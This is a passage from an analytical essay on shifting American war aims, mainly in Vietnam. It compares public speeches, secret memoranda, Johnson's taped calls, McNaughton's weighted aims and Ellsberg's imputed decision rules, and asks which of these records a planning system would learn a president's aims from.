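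| The leader's own fate | Leaders of mixed regimes keep or raise their demands while losing; democratic leaders and dictators settle | German peace terms, 1914–16 | Only a partial fit with Trump, who sought a deal but did not leave |
| Aims that begin in the war | New demands follow particular events and are missing from earlier papers | The Strait of Hormuz; prisoners in Korea from 1952 | Korean unification, which officials already wanted |

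Researchers who study many wars at once usually can't see these changes. Patricia Sullivan's work on why powerful states lose limited wars is a good example, even though it takes aims more seriously than most. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), she argued that a strong state can predict fairly well how many lives and how much money a war will take when it can achieve its aims by force, but predicts badly when success depends on the enemy's cooperation. Against Iran, for example, American forces could sink ships without Iranian consent, but they need that consent for uranium to be diluted under an agreement or for tankers to pass unharmed.

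To test such ideas, Sullivan and a colleague built a dataset of military interventions by five major powers since 1945, recording one main political objective for each, such as removing a foreign government or defending territory. This makes it possible to compare more than a hundred cases and ask whether each state got what it wanted. But in Korea the United States achieved its aim of June 1950 and failed to achieve its aim of October 1950, so recording a single objective leaves out one of those results. A researcher could split the war into separate interventions whenever the aim changed, but would then have to decide whether Truman's aim changed on 11 September, when he approved the paper, or on 7 October, when the United Nations voted.

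The loss is worse for anyone who hopes to learn from such data whether war aims are stable. If a table gives each war one objective, it can't show aims changing within a war, no matter how much the leaders' demands changed. A model trained on it would treat a war aim as a fixed property of the war, like its starting date, because the data would include no examples of a president who went to war over missiles and was fighting over a shipping lane by July.

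## How far did stated and private aims differ in Vietnam?

A table that gave each war a single objective would probably list the American aim in Vietnam as "an independent, non-communist South Vietnam". The surviving record is full enough to check that entry. As well as speeches, it includes secret directives, recordings of the president's telephone calls, and internal drafts that officials never meant to publish.

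In 1954, after communist-led forces had defeated France, a conference at Geneva divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel and called for nationwide elections two years later. Communists governed the North from Hanoi. In the South, the American-backed government of Ngo Dinh Diem refused to hold the elections, and by the early 1960s it was fighting the Viet Cong, guerrillas whom Hanoi supported. President Kennedy sent thousands of military advisers. In July 1962 optimistic officials planned to cut a force of 12,000 to 1,500 by 1968, but *Pentagon Papers Part IV B 4* reports that they abandoned the plan in March 1964. By then Diem and Kennedy were dead and South Vietnam had its third government in four months.

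President Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent the first combat units to South Vietnam in March 1965, then decided on a large ground war in July. More than half a million American troops were in Vietnam by 1968. President Nixon withdrew them in stages, the two sides signed a ceasefire in January 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975.

### What the government declared in public and in secret

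Johnson's best-known public statement of the American aim in Vietnam is his speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April 1965. He said the objective was "the independence of South Viet-Nam, and its freedom from attack", that the United States wanted nothing for itself, and that he was willing to hold talks without conditions. He also said that people from Berlin to Thailand relied on American promises and would lose confidence if he abandoned this one. A speech like this has several authors and several audiences, including voters, allies and Hanoi, so it is good evidence of the aims Johnson was willing to be held to, but weaker evidence of the terms he would have accepted.

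Historians usually cite *National Security Action Memorandum No. 288* (Bundy, 1964), dated 17 March 1964, for the secret version of the aim, but the two-paragraph directive contains no statement of aims. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, signed it to record that the president had approved a report by the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and to order officials to carry it out. The famous sentence, "We seek an independent non-Communist South Vietnam", comes from McNamara's report. He added that the country need not host Western bases or join an alliance. If it fell, he expected most of Southeast Asia to come under communist control or influence, and he thought the rest of the world saw the war as a test of whether America could help a country resist a communist insurgency.

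The administration stated much the same basic aim in public. On the day Johnson approved the report, the White House (1964) promised help for as long as it took to bring "Communist aggression and terrorism under control". On 26 March, McNamara rejected both withdrawal and neutralization, which would have left South Vietnam allied to neither side, in a speech described in Realtime 1960s' *U.S. to Boost Effort in Vietnam*. Johnson and his senior advisers had approved the text two days earlier.

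The public version differed from the private one in what it left out. McNamara told Johnson that the stakes were high "purely in terms of foreign policy" and that "domestic factors" increased them, but he didn't explain what those factors were. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published record of its diplomacy, an earlier draft also discussed second-best outcomes that the United States might accept in a negotiation. These terms would have kept most of the 1954 Geneva agreement, with better policing of the borders, but without the nationwide elections or the limits on foreign military aid. The passage was dropped between 5 March and 16 March and is missing from the report that Johnson approved. William Bundy's fallback aim was also dropped, at the end of the year.

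The history of the drafts also makes Johnson's approval harder to interpret. William Bundy wrote the first version over a weekend, before McNamara left for Saigon to assess the war, as a possible framework for McNamara's report on the trip. On 2 March, Johnson asked McNamara by telephone for a short paper that he could "commit to memory". The transcript in Investigating U.S. History's *Lyndon Johnson and 1960s Political Culture* shows Johnson starting to dictate the courses of action it should list. The two-page summary he received that day gave the American purpose as helping the Vietnamese "maintain their independence". If a president helps to write the advice he then approves, his approval may show that he already agreed with it, or only that he needed something to say.

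The sentence affected later decisions, whatever Johnson meant by it. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c* reports that officials preparing the options of November 1964 rejected withdrawal almost without considering it, because it conflicted with the commitment in NSAM 288. An official aim can rule out options even if the leader who approved it has doubts.

### What Johnson said on the telephone

Johnson had such doubts ten weeks after he approved the report. On the morning of 27 May 1964 he called Richard Russell, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and about half an hour later he spoke to McGeorge Bundy. His office recording system taped both calls.

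In the Presidential Recordings Program's transcript *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, Russell called Vietnam "the damned worst mess I ever saw", and President Johnson replied that he had felt that way for six months. Johnson asked how important Vietnam was to the United States. "It isn't important a damn bit," Russell said, though he then granted that it mattered psychologically. Johnson worried that if America ignored its treaty in Southeast Asia, nobody would trust its other treaties. He also asked whether Congress would impeach a president who ran out, and Russell thought not. Johnson described a sergeant on his staff who had six children, and said the thought of sending such a man to Vietnam made chills run up his back. He told Russell he lacked the nerve to do it but could see no other way out.

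Johnson was blunter with Bundy. In the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*, he asked, "What the hell is Vietnam worth to me?" and then what it was worth to the country. He said he didn't think it was worth fighting for, and he didn't think the United States could get out. Minutes later he warned that if you start running from the communists, they may chase you into your own kitchen. He dismissed Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted a negotiated way out, as spineless. He then arranged to hear Walter Lippmann, a columnist who favoured neutralization, argue the question with McNamara that afternoon.

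Mark Lawrence, a historian at the University of Texas, discusses the Bundy call in *LBJ and Vietnam* (Lawrence). The older view among historians was that Johnson thought defending South Vietnam was vital and was sure he would win. The kitchen remark and the contempt for Mansfield support the idea that he thought it vital, but elsewhere in the call he doubts both that the country mattered and that America could succeed. Lawrence thinks it impossible to say which set of ideas reflected Johnson's real view, because he held both at once.

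These recordings are the closest we have to Johnson thinking aloud, but he was talking to Russell, who had opposed American involvement from the start. Johnson may have been sounding him out, or looking for sympathy from an old friend. Johnson also knew about the tapes. Still, it is hard to see what he would have gained by pretending to be confused. His question, "What is it worth?", is about V, the value of each outcome in the model of President Sorel, and he was asking it after he had approved an official answer. He had stronger views on what he wanted to avoid, which included a war with China, soldiers' deaths, a broken promise and disgrace at home. Every course open to him risked at least one of these.

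Bundy's reply helps explain why other officials' papers are a poor guide to the president's aims. He suggested that Johnson could threaten Hanoi without first deciding whether to carry out the threat, as Bundy thought Kennedy had done at least once. Bundy said that officials further from the president found it hard to be firm when they weren't clear what he had decided, "and yet you must safeguard that decision". If Johnson followed this advice, his staff were writing plans without knowing his aim.

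### McNaughton's percentages

The most quoted private statement of American aims is the work of John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and one of McNamara's closest aides. He wrote it on 24 March 1965, two weeks after the first marines landed and two weeks before the Johns Hopkins speech. In the text reproduced as Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re* (1965), he divided the aims as follows:

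| Share | US aim |
|---|---|
| 70% | To avoid a humiliating defeat, which would damage America's reputation as a guarantor |
| 20% | To keep South Vietnam, and then the territory next to it, out of Chinese hands |
| 10% | To let the people of South Vietnam enjoy a better and freer way of life |

He also wanted to come out of the crisis without "unacceptable taint" from the methods used. He explicitly ruled out the aim to "help a friend". Yet later in the same paper he said one purpose of bombing the North was "to show the world the lengths to which US will go for a friend". The two lines are consistent if his aim was for other countries to see America helping.

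McNaughton didn't explain what the percentages measured. They might describe how much each reason had contributed to American policy, or they might be weights for scoring outcomes. A planning system would be tempted to use them as weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.7R + 0.2T + 0.1P$$

Here R, T and P run from 0 to 1 and stand for how well an outcome serves reputation, territory and the people of South Vietnam. If the United States fights hard for years and loses anyway, it preserves some of its reputation and achieves nothing else, so R is 0.6, T and P are 0, and the outcome scores 0.42. An early neutral settlement might look weak but spare the South Vietnamese most of the war, so we give it 0.2 for reputation, 0.6 for territory and 0.8 for the people. It scores 0.34. If we swap the weights on reputation and the people, the settlement scores 0.70 and the defeat scores 0.06. All the scores are invented,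 but McNaughton reasoned somewhat like this. He wrote that however badly things went in Southeast Asia, America had to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy badly.

The paper may not reflect what Johnson wanted. Its heading shows that it was a first draft from McNaughton to McNamara, and nothing in it shows that the president read it. McNaughton also had some reason to write what McNamara already thought. According to a chapter of his biography, *Chapter VI Numbed* (2011), he told McNamara in January 1966 that he was interested in four more senior posts in the department. But a paper this frank would have been a strange way to flatter McNamara, and it is probably a fair picture of how the two men talked.

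There is better evidence that Johnson shared the concern with reputation. Early in 1965, McGeorge Bundy told him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that American prestige was "directly at risk in Vietnam". Johnson had raised the same worry with Russell a year before, and he expressed a version of it publicly at Johns Hopkins. So the president shared McNaughton's first aim, but nobody can show that he gave it 70 percent of the weight. Johnson also talked to Russell about what Congress and the voters would do to a president who left Vietnam, a concern that is not on McNaughton's list.

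McNaughton's ranking of American aims was less settled than his round numbers suggest. On 4 January 1965, in *A Pentagon Official Observes the Situation in South Vietnam* (McNaughton, 1965), he named two American stakes, "buffer real estate" near Thailand and Malaysia and "our reputation", and ranked reputation higher. Later that month, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, McNamara pencilled his approval beside another McNaughton statement, that the aim was "not to help friend, but to contain China". By March, McNaughton gave containing China only 20 percent of the weight.

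In January 1966 McNaughton wrote that the American objective was "to avoid humiliation". American troops had been fighting for ten months, and Johnson had stopped bombing the North for 37 days to see whether Hanoi would negotiate. McNaughton thought the reasons for going into Vietnam had been varied but had become largely academic, and that the United States was staying "solely" to preserve its reputation as a guarantor. He gave no new percentages, but "solely" excludes the two aims he had earlier weighted at 20 and 10 percent.

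This was partly an effect of the war. McNaughton argued that each time the United States had raised its commitment to avoid the damage of defaulting, it had made a later default more damaging. But the narrower aim also made him more flexible about Vietnam. If only reputation mattered, the United States needed only to prevent the North from taking the South by force. A coalition government that included communists could be acceptable, as could a neutral or even anti-American government. He expected some people to call anything less than a Western-oriented, non-communist government a default, and he said they were wrong. This came close to repudiating the aim in NSAM 288, which was still official policy.

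### The courses before Johnson in July 1965

McNaughton, an adviser, ranked the aims in his drafts. In July 1965, when Johnson had to choose between sending an army and finding a way out of the war, his advisers linked different courses of action to different aims.

McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, described three options. The United States could withdraw on the best terms available, which he thought would almost certainly be humiliating. It could hold on with about 75,000 troops and probably face the same choice later from a weaker position. He recommended the third option, which was to expand quickly to roughly 175,000 troops while pressing for talks. He wanted a favorable settlement in which the Viet Cong stopped fighting, infiltration from the North shrank to a trickle, and South Vietnam stayed independent. He hoped its government would be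 friendly but accepted that it might be truly neutral.

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, wanted a settlement that would achieve "less than our stated objectives". In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1965), dated 1 July, he warned that once Americans had suffered heavy casualties, the country could not stop short of complete success without national humiliation, and that humiliation was the more likely result. A companion paper, *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, proposed that Johnson decide firmly against sending ground troops into combat, then give Saigon's quarrelling factions a month to form a government of national unity. If they failed, he would reconsider American support. Ball expected the plan either to bring down the government in Saigon or to provoke it to go it alone, and thought a long, dignified departure could follow.

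Ball and McNamara were both trying to protect America's standing, though their aims look opposite. McNamara expected lasting harm from a withdrawal, while Ball thought that the world already regarded the Saigon government as "a joke" and would see a careful exit as a sign of maturity. Suppose an exit in 1965 would certainly have lowered America's reputation by 30 points, and a defeat after a large war would have lowered it by 100. Then exit is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of defeat above 30 percent. Ball put that chance above half, and McNamara believed there was a good chance of success, so the two men could have disagreed about the war without disagreeing about its purpose. The historians quoted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online* also see a difference in attitude, because only Ball was willing to accept a certain but limited humiliation to avoid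 a greater one that was only likely.

The same Pentagon study treats the decision differently in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, which calls the argument over troops "more basically, a debate over objectives". Once officials had agreed neither to leave nor to settle for a stalemate, a large force made more sense than a small one. When "it emerged" that the objective was to defeat the enemy on the ground, search-and-destroy operations prevailed over the cautious alternative, holding a few coastal enclaves. This account fits the generals' side well but Ball's less well, since he mainly disputed the forecasts. The words "it emerged" suggest that nobody could say when the government had chosen this objective.

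McNamara sent Johnson his three courses, with a recommendation, on 20 July, apparently after Johnson had made his decision. According to the chronology in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, told McNamara on 17 July that Johnson had approved the plan for 34 American battalions. Johnson may still have been ready to change his mind. But an AI that learned from the memorandum and the decision in the order their dates suggest would get the sequence wrong.

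### How clear were the aims to the people fighting the war?

In a 1975 article, the political scientist Hugh Arnold listed 22 separate rationales that officials gave for American involvement in Indochina between 1949 and 1967. The list covers four presidents, and one aim can have many reasons, so it is a little unfair to use the number to mock the war effort, as people often do. A president who wanted only to keep South Vietnam out of communist hands could sincerely have cited the domino theory, treaty obligations and the rights of small nations. Still, the reasons imply different points at which the United States could stop. If Saigon asked it to leave, it could do so if its aim was to keep a promise to Saigon, but it would have to find another way to stay if its aim was to contain China.

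For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held command in Vietnam. About two thirds replied, and almost 70 percent of those said that the objectives had been less than clear. They answered after the Americans had left, when unclear orders from Washington were a convenient explanation for failure. But they had received the orders themselves, and they surely knew the official phrase about an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. Most of them seem not to have understood what it required them to achieve.

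More than three years after NSAM 288, senior officers were still arguing with the Pentagon's civilians about what the war was for. In May 1967 McNaughton's office drafted a paper for the president that opposed further troop increases and proposed a strategy of "slow progress". The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the draft was part of an "alarming pattern" that suggested a major realignment of American objectives, and asked that nobody consider it further.

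### Which text should a learner train on?

Suppose an engineer in 1966 had wanted to teach a planning system the president's aims, and had access to everything. One way to compare the possible aims is to ask how well each would have been met if the war had ended with a neutral coalition government in Saigon that included communists.

| Training text | Verdict on a neutral coalition |
|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins speech, April 1965 | Acceptable if the South Vietnamese chose it freely |
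| McNamara's report, March 1964 | A step towards a communist takeover |
| Johnson's calls, May 1964 | Unlikely to be on offer, and no clear view on whether he would want it |
| McNaughton's first draft, March 1965 | Somewhere between victory and defeat, depending on how America looked |
| McNaughton's paper, January 1966 | Acceptable, if the North had not imposed it by force |

A system trained on the speech would be more permissive than one trained on the secret report, although the two state nearly the same aim. Speeches also outnumber every other kind of text, so a system trained on everything would mostly learn the public version unless someone gave the rare private papers more weight.

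The copies such a system would find today also have defects. The classroom extract in Vancouver Island University's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964) stops just before the sentence about domestic factors. Time dated McNaughton's percentages a month too early. One teaching site introduces Ball's July memorandum as a letter to Bundy, while another lists it as *“Compromise Solution for South Vietnam” Presented to the President*. An engineer who wanted to know what Johnson had read would need to settle which was right.

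McNamara's report is formally the best source for American aims because it is the only text here that Johnson approved as policy. A system that preferred an aide's private theory to the president's signed decision would be doing something no staff officer is allowed to do. But the report does not rank the outcomes short of success, which were the only ones available by 1966. McNaughton ranked them without the authority to do so. Johnson had that authority, but on the one morning when we can hear him raise the question directly, he asked Bundy for the answer.

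## Do the Vietnam decisions reveal aims or constraints?

Johnson could not say what Vietnam was worth to him, but he kept making decisions about it, and those decisions are evidence too. Economists call a preference inferred only from a person's choices a "revealed preference."

Daniel Ellsberg, a defense analyst, made the best-known attempt to work out presidents' goals in Vietnam this way. He had helped write the Pentagon's secret history of the war, which he gave to the press in 1971. The papers showed him what advisers had predicted for each option and which one the president chose. Ellsberg thought presidents had knowingly chosen courses that probably wouldn't win, whereas many people believed they had stumbled into a quagmire because each step looked at the time like the last one needed. Kirkus Reviews (1972) quotes his picture of "a leader striding with his eyes open" into what he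 sees as quicksand, in its review of the book in which he revised his argument. A president who knowingly makes such a choice must want something other than victory, and Ellsberg tried to state what it was.

### Three rules for a president in a crisis

Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, proposed three rules that he thought would reproduce the main American decisions in Vietnam. Rule 1 is not to lose South Vietnam to communist control, or appear likely to, before the next election. Rule 2 is to avoid the following steps, which stand roughly in order, unless Rule 1 requires them in this crisis or required them in an earlier one:

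1. Bomb South Vietnam or Laos.
2. Bomb North Vietnam.
3. Send American combat troops to Vietnam.
4. Send them into Laos or Cambodia.
5. Impose wartime controls at home.
6. Destroy Hanoi, Haiphong or the North's dikes, or mine Haiphong harbour.
7. Mobilise the reserves.
8. Take over Saigon's government and army outright.
9. Invade the North.
10. Turn to nuclear weapons.

Rule 3 is that, within these limits, the president should keep the risk of losing in the next six months as low as he can without a new step. If that risk is still significant, he should take the smallest step that makes it very low. He should also make full use of every measure he has already allowed himself, to improve the chance of eventually winning, and avoid anything that looks like giving up on that.

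Ellsberg wrote the rules in words, but they amount to a short calculation. Let *L(a)* be the chance that an action *a* leads to the loss of the South within six months, and ε the small risk that the president will tolerate. Let *A*ₖ be all the actions that use no step beyond number *k*, and *k*₀ the highest step he has already taken. He goes as far up the list as

$$k^* = \min\{\,k \ge k_0 : L(a) \le \varepsilon \text{ for some } a \in A_k\,\}$$

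and then, among the actions that are safe enough at that level, picks the one with the best chance of an eventual win.

Suppose the president will tolerate a 10 percent risk of losing the South within six months. His advisers put the risk at 60 percent with no new step, 50 percent if he bombs Laos, 35 percent if he also bombs the North, and 5 percent if he sends combat troops. He sends the troops, because only that brings the risk below his limit. Sending them on into Laos to cut the enemy's supply route might triple the chance of an eventual win, but he refuses because the risk is already low enough. These figures are invented, but they show how the rules can lead a president to turn down the plans most likely to win.

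### The rules applied, 1950 to 1968

The table sets the main decisions beside the list.

| Date | Crisis | President's choice | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–52 | France is struggling against the communists | Truman pays a third to a half of the cost of France's war | None |
| 1961 | The Viet Cong are gaining on the Saigon government | Kennedy sends more advisers, but no combat units | None openly |
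| December 1964 | Saigon may fall within months | Johnson approves air strikes on supply routes in Laos | 1 |
| February 1965 | Attacks kill 32 Americans | Johnson begins sustained bombing of the North | 2 |
| March 1965 | Saigon's army is still losing | Johnson sends the first combat battalions | 3 |
| July 1965 | Saigon's army suffers more defeats | Johnson agrees to send 100,000 more troops, but doesn't call up the reserves | 3, on a much larger scale |

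The rules also explain decisions that look odd if the aim was to win. In November 1961 Kennedy's advisers told him to accept all of their proposals or expect little improvement, and he accepted about half. By spring 1964 Johnson's planners had agreed that the existing policy was failing, but they hoped to delay any escalation until after the presidential election. The working group that drew up Options A, B and C started on 3 November, the day Johnson won. Because Rule 3 calls for full use of any step already taken, a few battalions in March 1965 could grow into an army of half a million without a new entry in the last column.

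Ellsberg described a cycle that carried the policy from one crisis to the next. An escalation prevents defeat, and the early results look good. Reports from the field grow more cheerful until officials believe the optimism they first offered to the public. The administration then adopts more ambitious goals, but the president refuses to take a larger step to achieve them. Meanwhile Hanoi matches the American effort, as the intelligence agencies had usually predicted, and the next crisis begins. If Ellsberg is right, officials' war aims depended partly on how recently the United States had escalated. A system that learned those aims from memoranda of late 1967, one of the optimistic periods, would have learned aims that officials probably would not have endorsed two years earlier.

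The fit is impressive, but Ellsberg knew what had happened when he wrote the list. He had also changed the rules. *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) quotes an earlier version in which Rule 2 was not to commit ground troops to a land war in Asia, which Johnson did in 1965. The later version allows for this by letting Rule 1 override Rule 2. Ellsberg also let the president judge what was minimally necessary, allowed neighbouring steps to swap places, and claimed to explain only major escalations, not the years between them. And because the list runs roughly from less to more drastic, any cautious president would take the steps in something like this order, whether he cared about elections, communism or his place in history.

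In 1954 Eisenhower declined to intervene to save the French, and the communists took the northern half of Vietnam. He won re-election comfortably two years later. Ellsberg's Rule 1 applies only to the South, so the loss of the North doesn't break it, but a president who studied 1954 might have concluded that voters could forgive a partial defeat.

### When only victory and defeat count

While studying the decisions of 1961, Ellsberg noticed a recurring type of argument, which he describes in *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (1999). An adviser says that his plan is the only one with any chance of winning, or the only one that rules out defeat in the near future, or both. He doesn't say how large the chance is, or how much harm a failed attempt would do. Ellsberg thought such arguments made no sense as they stood, yet they usually prevailed over the alternatives.

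The Vietnam decisions would make sense to someone who valued victory at 1 and defeat at 0 and recognised nothing in between. For that person, a plan's expected value is just its probability of victory. Suppose a general offers President Sorel a plan with a 5 percent chance of driving out the rebels and a 95 percent chance of ruining her country. The alternative is a ceasefire that will certainly leave the rebels in their province. If she counts only victory and defeat, the plan scores 0.05 and the ceasefire scores 0, so she chooses the plan. If she instead values victory at 100, the ceasefire at 60 and ruin at −500, the plan scores −470 and she takes the ceasefire.

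Ellsberg wrote that presidents acted "as if" a lost election were as bad as a ruined country when humiliation was certain and near and the larger disaster was only possible and further off. He didn't claim that they really believed this. His further proposal, that a leader will endanger any number of people to avoid an otherwise certain loss of power, goes too far. In March 1968, as public support for the war dwindled, Johnson gave up his campaign for re-election and began to reduce the bombing, although most of the list was still untried.

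Ellsberg treated avoiding defeat and having a chance of victory as two versions of one pattern, but they lead to different choices. Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon's secret history, pointed out in a 1971 reply to Ellsberg and the historian Arthur Schlesinger that presidents rarely accepted their advisers' largest proposals, even though almost no others came with a promise of victory. Gelb recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Johnson the air war would succeed if he let them hit every target at once for eight weeks. Johnson instead released the targets gradually over four years. From 1965 Gen. William Westmoreland, the American commander, repeatedly asked to send troops into Laos and Cambodia, and Johnson never agreed. A president who cared only about victory would have accepted these plans. So if presidents did reason in ones and zeros, they must have counted a stalemate as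 a 1.

### Is the election rule an aim?

Ellsberg called his rules "imputed", meaning that he attributed them to presidents because they fitted the decisions, not because any president had stated them. In the terms of the Sorel model, he recovered a preference over policies, which specifies what a president will do in a given crisis with given options. This can help predict the next decision while circumstances remain similar, but it doesn't establish which outcomes the president wanted.

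At least three kinds of president would obey Rule 1. One mainly wants to stay in office, and South Vietnam is a means to that. Another believes that a communist victory would endanger the rest of Asia, and would hold on whether or not an election was near. A third wants to leave Vietnam but sees the election as a constraint and waits until it has passed. Kennedy may have been the third kind, since his aide Kenneth O'Donnell later said Kennedy had told Senator Mike Mansfield that he would have to wait until after the 1964 election to get out. Trachtenberg, writing in a 2014 forum, thinks Kennedy did not feel bound to do whatever it took to prevent defeat. By contrast, a 2023 Passport review of Marc Selverstone's book on Kennedy's withdrawal plans reports that Kennedy's goal was "to win the war". Kennedy died before the election, so we don't know what he would have done after it.

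Ellsberg knew that his rules left the presidents' motives open. Gelb and Betts quote him as saying that "the mix of motives behind this judgment can vary with circumstances and Presidents". He claimed only that domestic political motives had nearly always been present since 1950, and would have been enough to produce the decisions even when strategic worries were not urgent. The presidents could still have made those decisions for other reasons.

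The three presidents would have acted differently without an election to face, and twice during the war a president was nearly in that position. Johnson won by a landslide in November 1964 and did not have to face voters for another four years. Nixon won by a landslide in November 1972, and the Constitution barred him from running again.

### Johnson after the 1964 landslide

Logevall's *Choosing War* argues that American leaders fought in Vietnam to protect their personal credibility more than America's or their party's. His *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004) describes how much freedom Johnson had at the start of 1965. Large majorities of the public favoured negotiations, and also favoured keeping the American commitment at its existing level. The most senior Democrats in the Senate, including Richard Russell and Mike Mansfield, opposed sending an army. Most allied governments doubted that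 the war could be won, or that its outcome mattered much to Western security. Johnson had also just beaten Barry Goldwater, who had campaigned as the more warlike candidate.

The clearest evidence is a February 1965 memorandum in which the vice president, Hubert Humphrey, told Johnson that 1965 was "the year of minimum political risk" for cutting losses in Vietnam, because the administration could act without worrying about the Republican right. He also warned that a larger war would steadily increase opposition from liberals, independents and labour. Johnson responded by keeping him out of Vietnam meetings for most of a year.

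This is hard to reconcile with the view that Rule 1 was about holding office. Military advisers were predicting a war that would take about five years and half a million troops, and it would be at its height during the 1968 campaign. If Johnson mainly wanted to be re-elected, he had strong reason to take Humphrey's advice. Logevall concludes that Johnson feared the personal humiliation of defeat, and that he saw even a negotiated withdrawal as defeat. Johnson had declared late in 1963 that he would not be the president who lost Vietnam, and Logevall finds that he never wavered from this over the next year and a half.

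But Johnson may still have escalated to stay in office, if he misjudged the voters. He later claimed that the communist victory in China in 1949 had lost the Democrats the 1952 election. Logevall doubts this, and thinks the long war in Korea did more damage. But a president who believed it and wanted only to be re-elected would have escalated too. The decision alone can't tell us whether Johnson was vain and judged the voters correctly, or wanted to stay in office and misjudged them. Humphrey's memorandum shows that Johnson had heard the more accurate forecast, but not that he believed it.

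Gelb and Betts see leaders with less freedom and more conviction. They argue that the United States entered Vietnam deliberately, because its leaders thought it vital, for both international and domestic reasons, not to lose the country to communism by force. The pressures against losing also ruled out the actions that might have won, so presidents did the minimum necessary at each stage. They were pessimistic most of the time, and Gelb and Betts find widespread optimism only in late 1953, in 1957–59, in 1962 and early 1963, and in late 1967. Gelb and Betts call their subtitle, *The System Worked*, ironic because the American system of government produced a disaster even though it consistently pursued the aim on which most people agreed, compromised between the extremes, and heard the dissenters.

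Logevall agrees with Gelb and Betts on the main facts. He also finds that senior officials knew success was unlikely, and he quotes McNamara telling a British visitor in June 1965 that nobody at the centre talked about winning. They disagree about whether Johnson had a real alternative. Gelb and Betts's account implies that almost any president with the beliefs of the time would have escalated in 1965, while Logevall's implies that the choice depended a good deal on Johnson himself. Testing this directly would require a different president in the same position. Logevall's strongest indirect evidence is that so many experienced anticommunists, including Humphrey, advised against war in the same situation. That weakens the idea that the beliefs of the time determined the decision, though none of those men would have borne the blame for defeat.

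Gelb's view of how much each motive mattered seems to have shifted. In 1971 he objected that Ellsberg had made keeping the White House the overriding reason for the war, and argued that leaders went on mainly to preserve American prestige and avoid a larger war elsewhere. In his preface to the 2016 edition of the book, he wrote that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon cringed at what defeat would do to their personal fortunes, and that for presidents losing Vietnam meant losing the White House, "the ultimate domino". If one of the best-informed analysts of the war could give more weight to a different motive without changing his account of a single decision, the decisions don't establish how much each motive mattered.

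Bator, a deputy national security adviser to Johnson, offers another motive. In *No Good Choices*, he argues that Johnson escalated in July 1965 to protect the Great Society, his programme of laws on health, education, poverty and civil rights. The Voting Rights Act and Medicare were almost through Congress, and many other bills had barely started. Bator believes the programme would have died in Congress if Johnson had backed away in Vietnam. An open debate about a large war was almost as dangerous, because 20 senators from the Deep South and 14 conservative Republicans would have been enough to block a vote on a bill.

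Bator's evidence is what Johnson removed from the plan. Johnson rejected four other options: invading the North, adopting Westmoreland's plan with a full public explanation, holding at about 100,000 men, and withdrawing. He sent most of the troops Westmoreland wanted, but without a new resolution from Congress, a call-up of reserves, a tax increase or a prime-time speech. He announced a Supreme Court nomination at the same midday press conference as the deployment, which he said implied no change in policy. Johnson often said Truman should have asked Congress to declare war in Korea, so Bator thinks he must have had a powerful reason not to ask Congress himself.

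But others can explain the secrecy too. Under Ellsberg's Rule 2, a president would avoid mobilising the reserves for as long as he could. Logevall doubts that a debate threatened the Great Society, and suspects that Johnson feared losing the debate because it would have exposed how many people in Congress and the press opposed a larger war. Bator admits that evidence for his view is scarce, since no president could comfortably tell his advisers that he was misleading the country to protect Medicare. He was also fond of Johnson, and the motive he proposes is the most flattering one available. Still, he knew Johnson, and he usefully warns that in the telephone recordings Johnson was often talking to persuade, tease or let off steam, and showed little of what was on his mind when he came to decide.

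### Nixon after the 1972 landslide

Ellsberg first published his argument in the spring of 1971, while Nixon was still fighting the war, so Nixon's later decisions can test it. Nixon had already sent troops into Cambodia in April 1970, which is step 4 on Ellsberg's list. On 30 March 1972, in an election year and with few American troops left in the South, North Vietnam launched its largest offensive so far. Nixon responded in May by mining Haiphong harbour, which is step 6, and by bombing the North without the pauses and restrictions that Johnson had imposed. He moved up the list when a crisis threatened defeat before an election, much as Ellsberg would expect. It isn't a clean prediction, though, because the version with the ten steps came out in July 1972, two months after the mining, and the Cambodian invasion was not a last-minute rescue of Saigon.

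In May 1970 Ellsberg told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Nixon administration had removed the word "non-Communist" from its internal statement of what it wanted in South Vietnam, but that its behaviour convinced him it still wanted South Vietnam to be non-Communist. That was a reasonable reading of the behaviour, but two years later an Oval Office microphone recorded Nixon saying that he could accept "almost anything" he could force on Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president.

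According to Miller Center's *No One Will Give a Damn* (2025), North Vietnam had just dropped its demand that Thieu resign when Nixon spoke with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, on 3 August 1972. Kissinger thought he had a real chance of a settlement. In Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 3 August 1972*, Nixon says that the North is so badly hurt that the South will probably do fairly well, but almost immediately adds that the South "probably can never even survive anyway". He says that winning the election is "terribly important" this year, and asks whether America can have a viable foreign policy if the North takes over the South a year or two later. Kissinger thinks it can, if the collapse looks like the result of South Vietnamese incompetence. He says they need a formula that "holds the thing together a year or two", because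 a collapse within three or four months would worry everybody, including the Chinese. If they settle in October, he says, "no one will give a damn" by January 1974.

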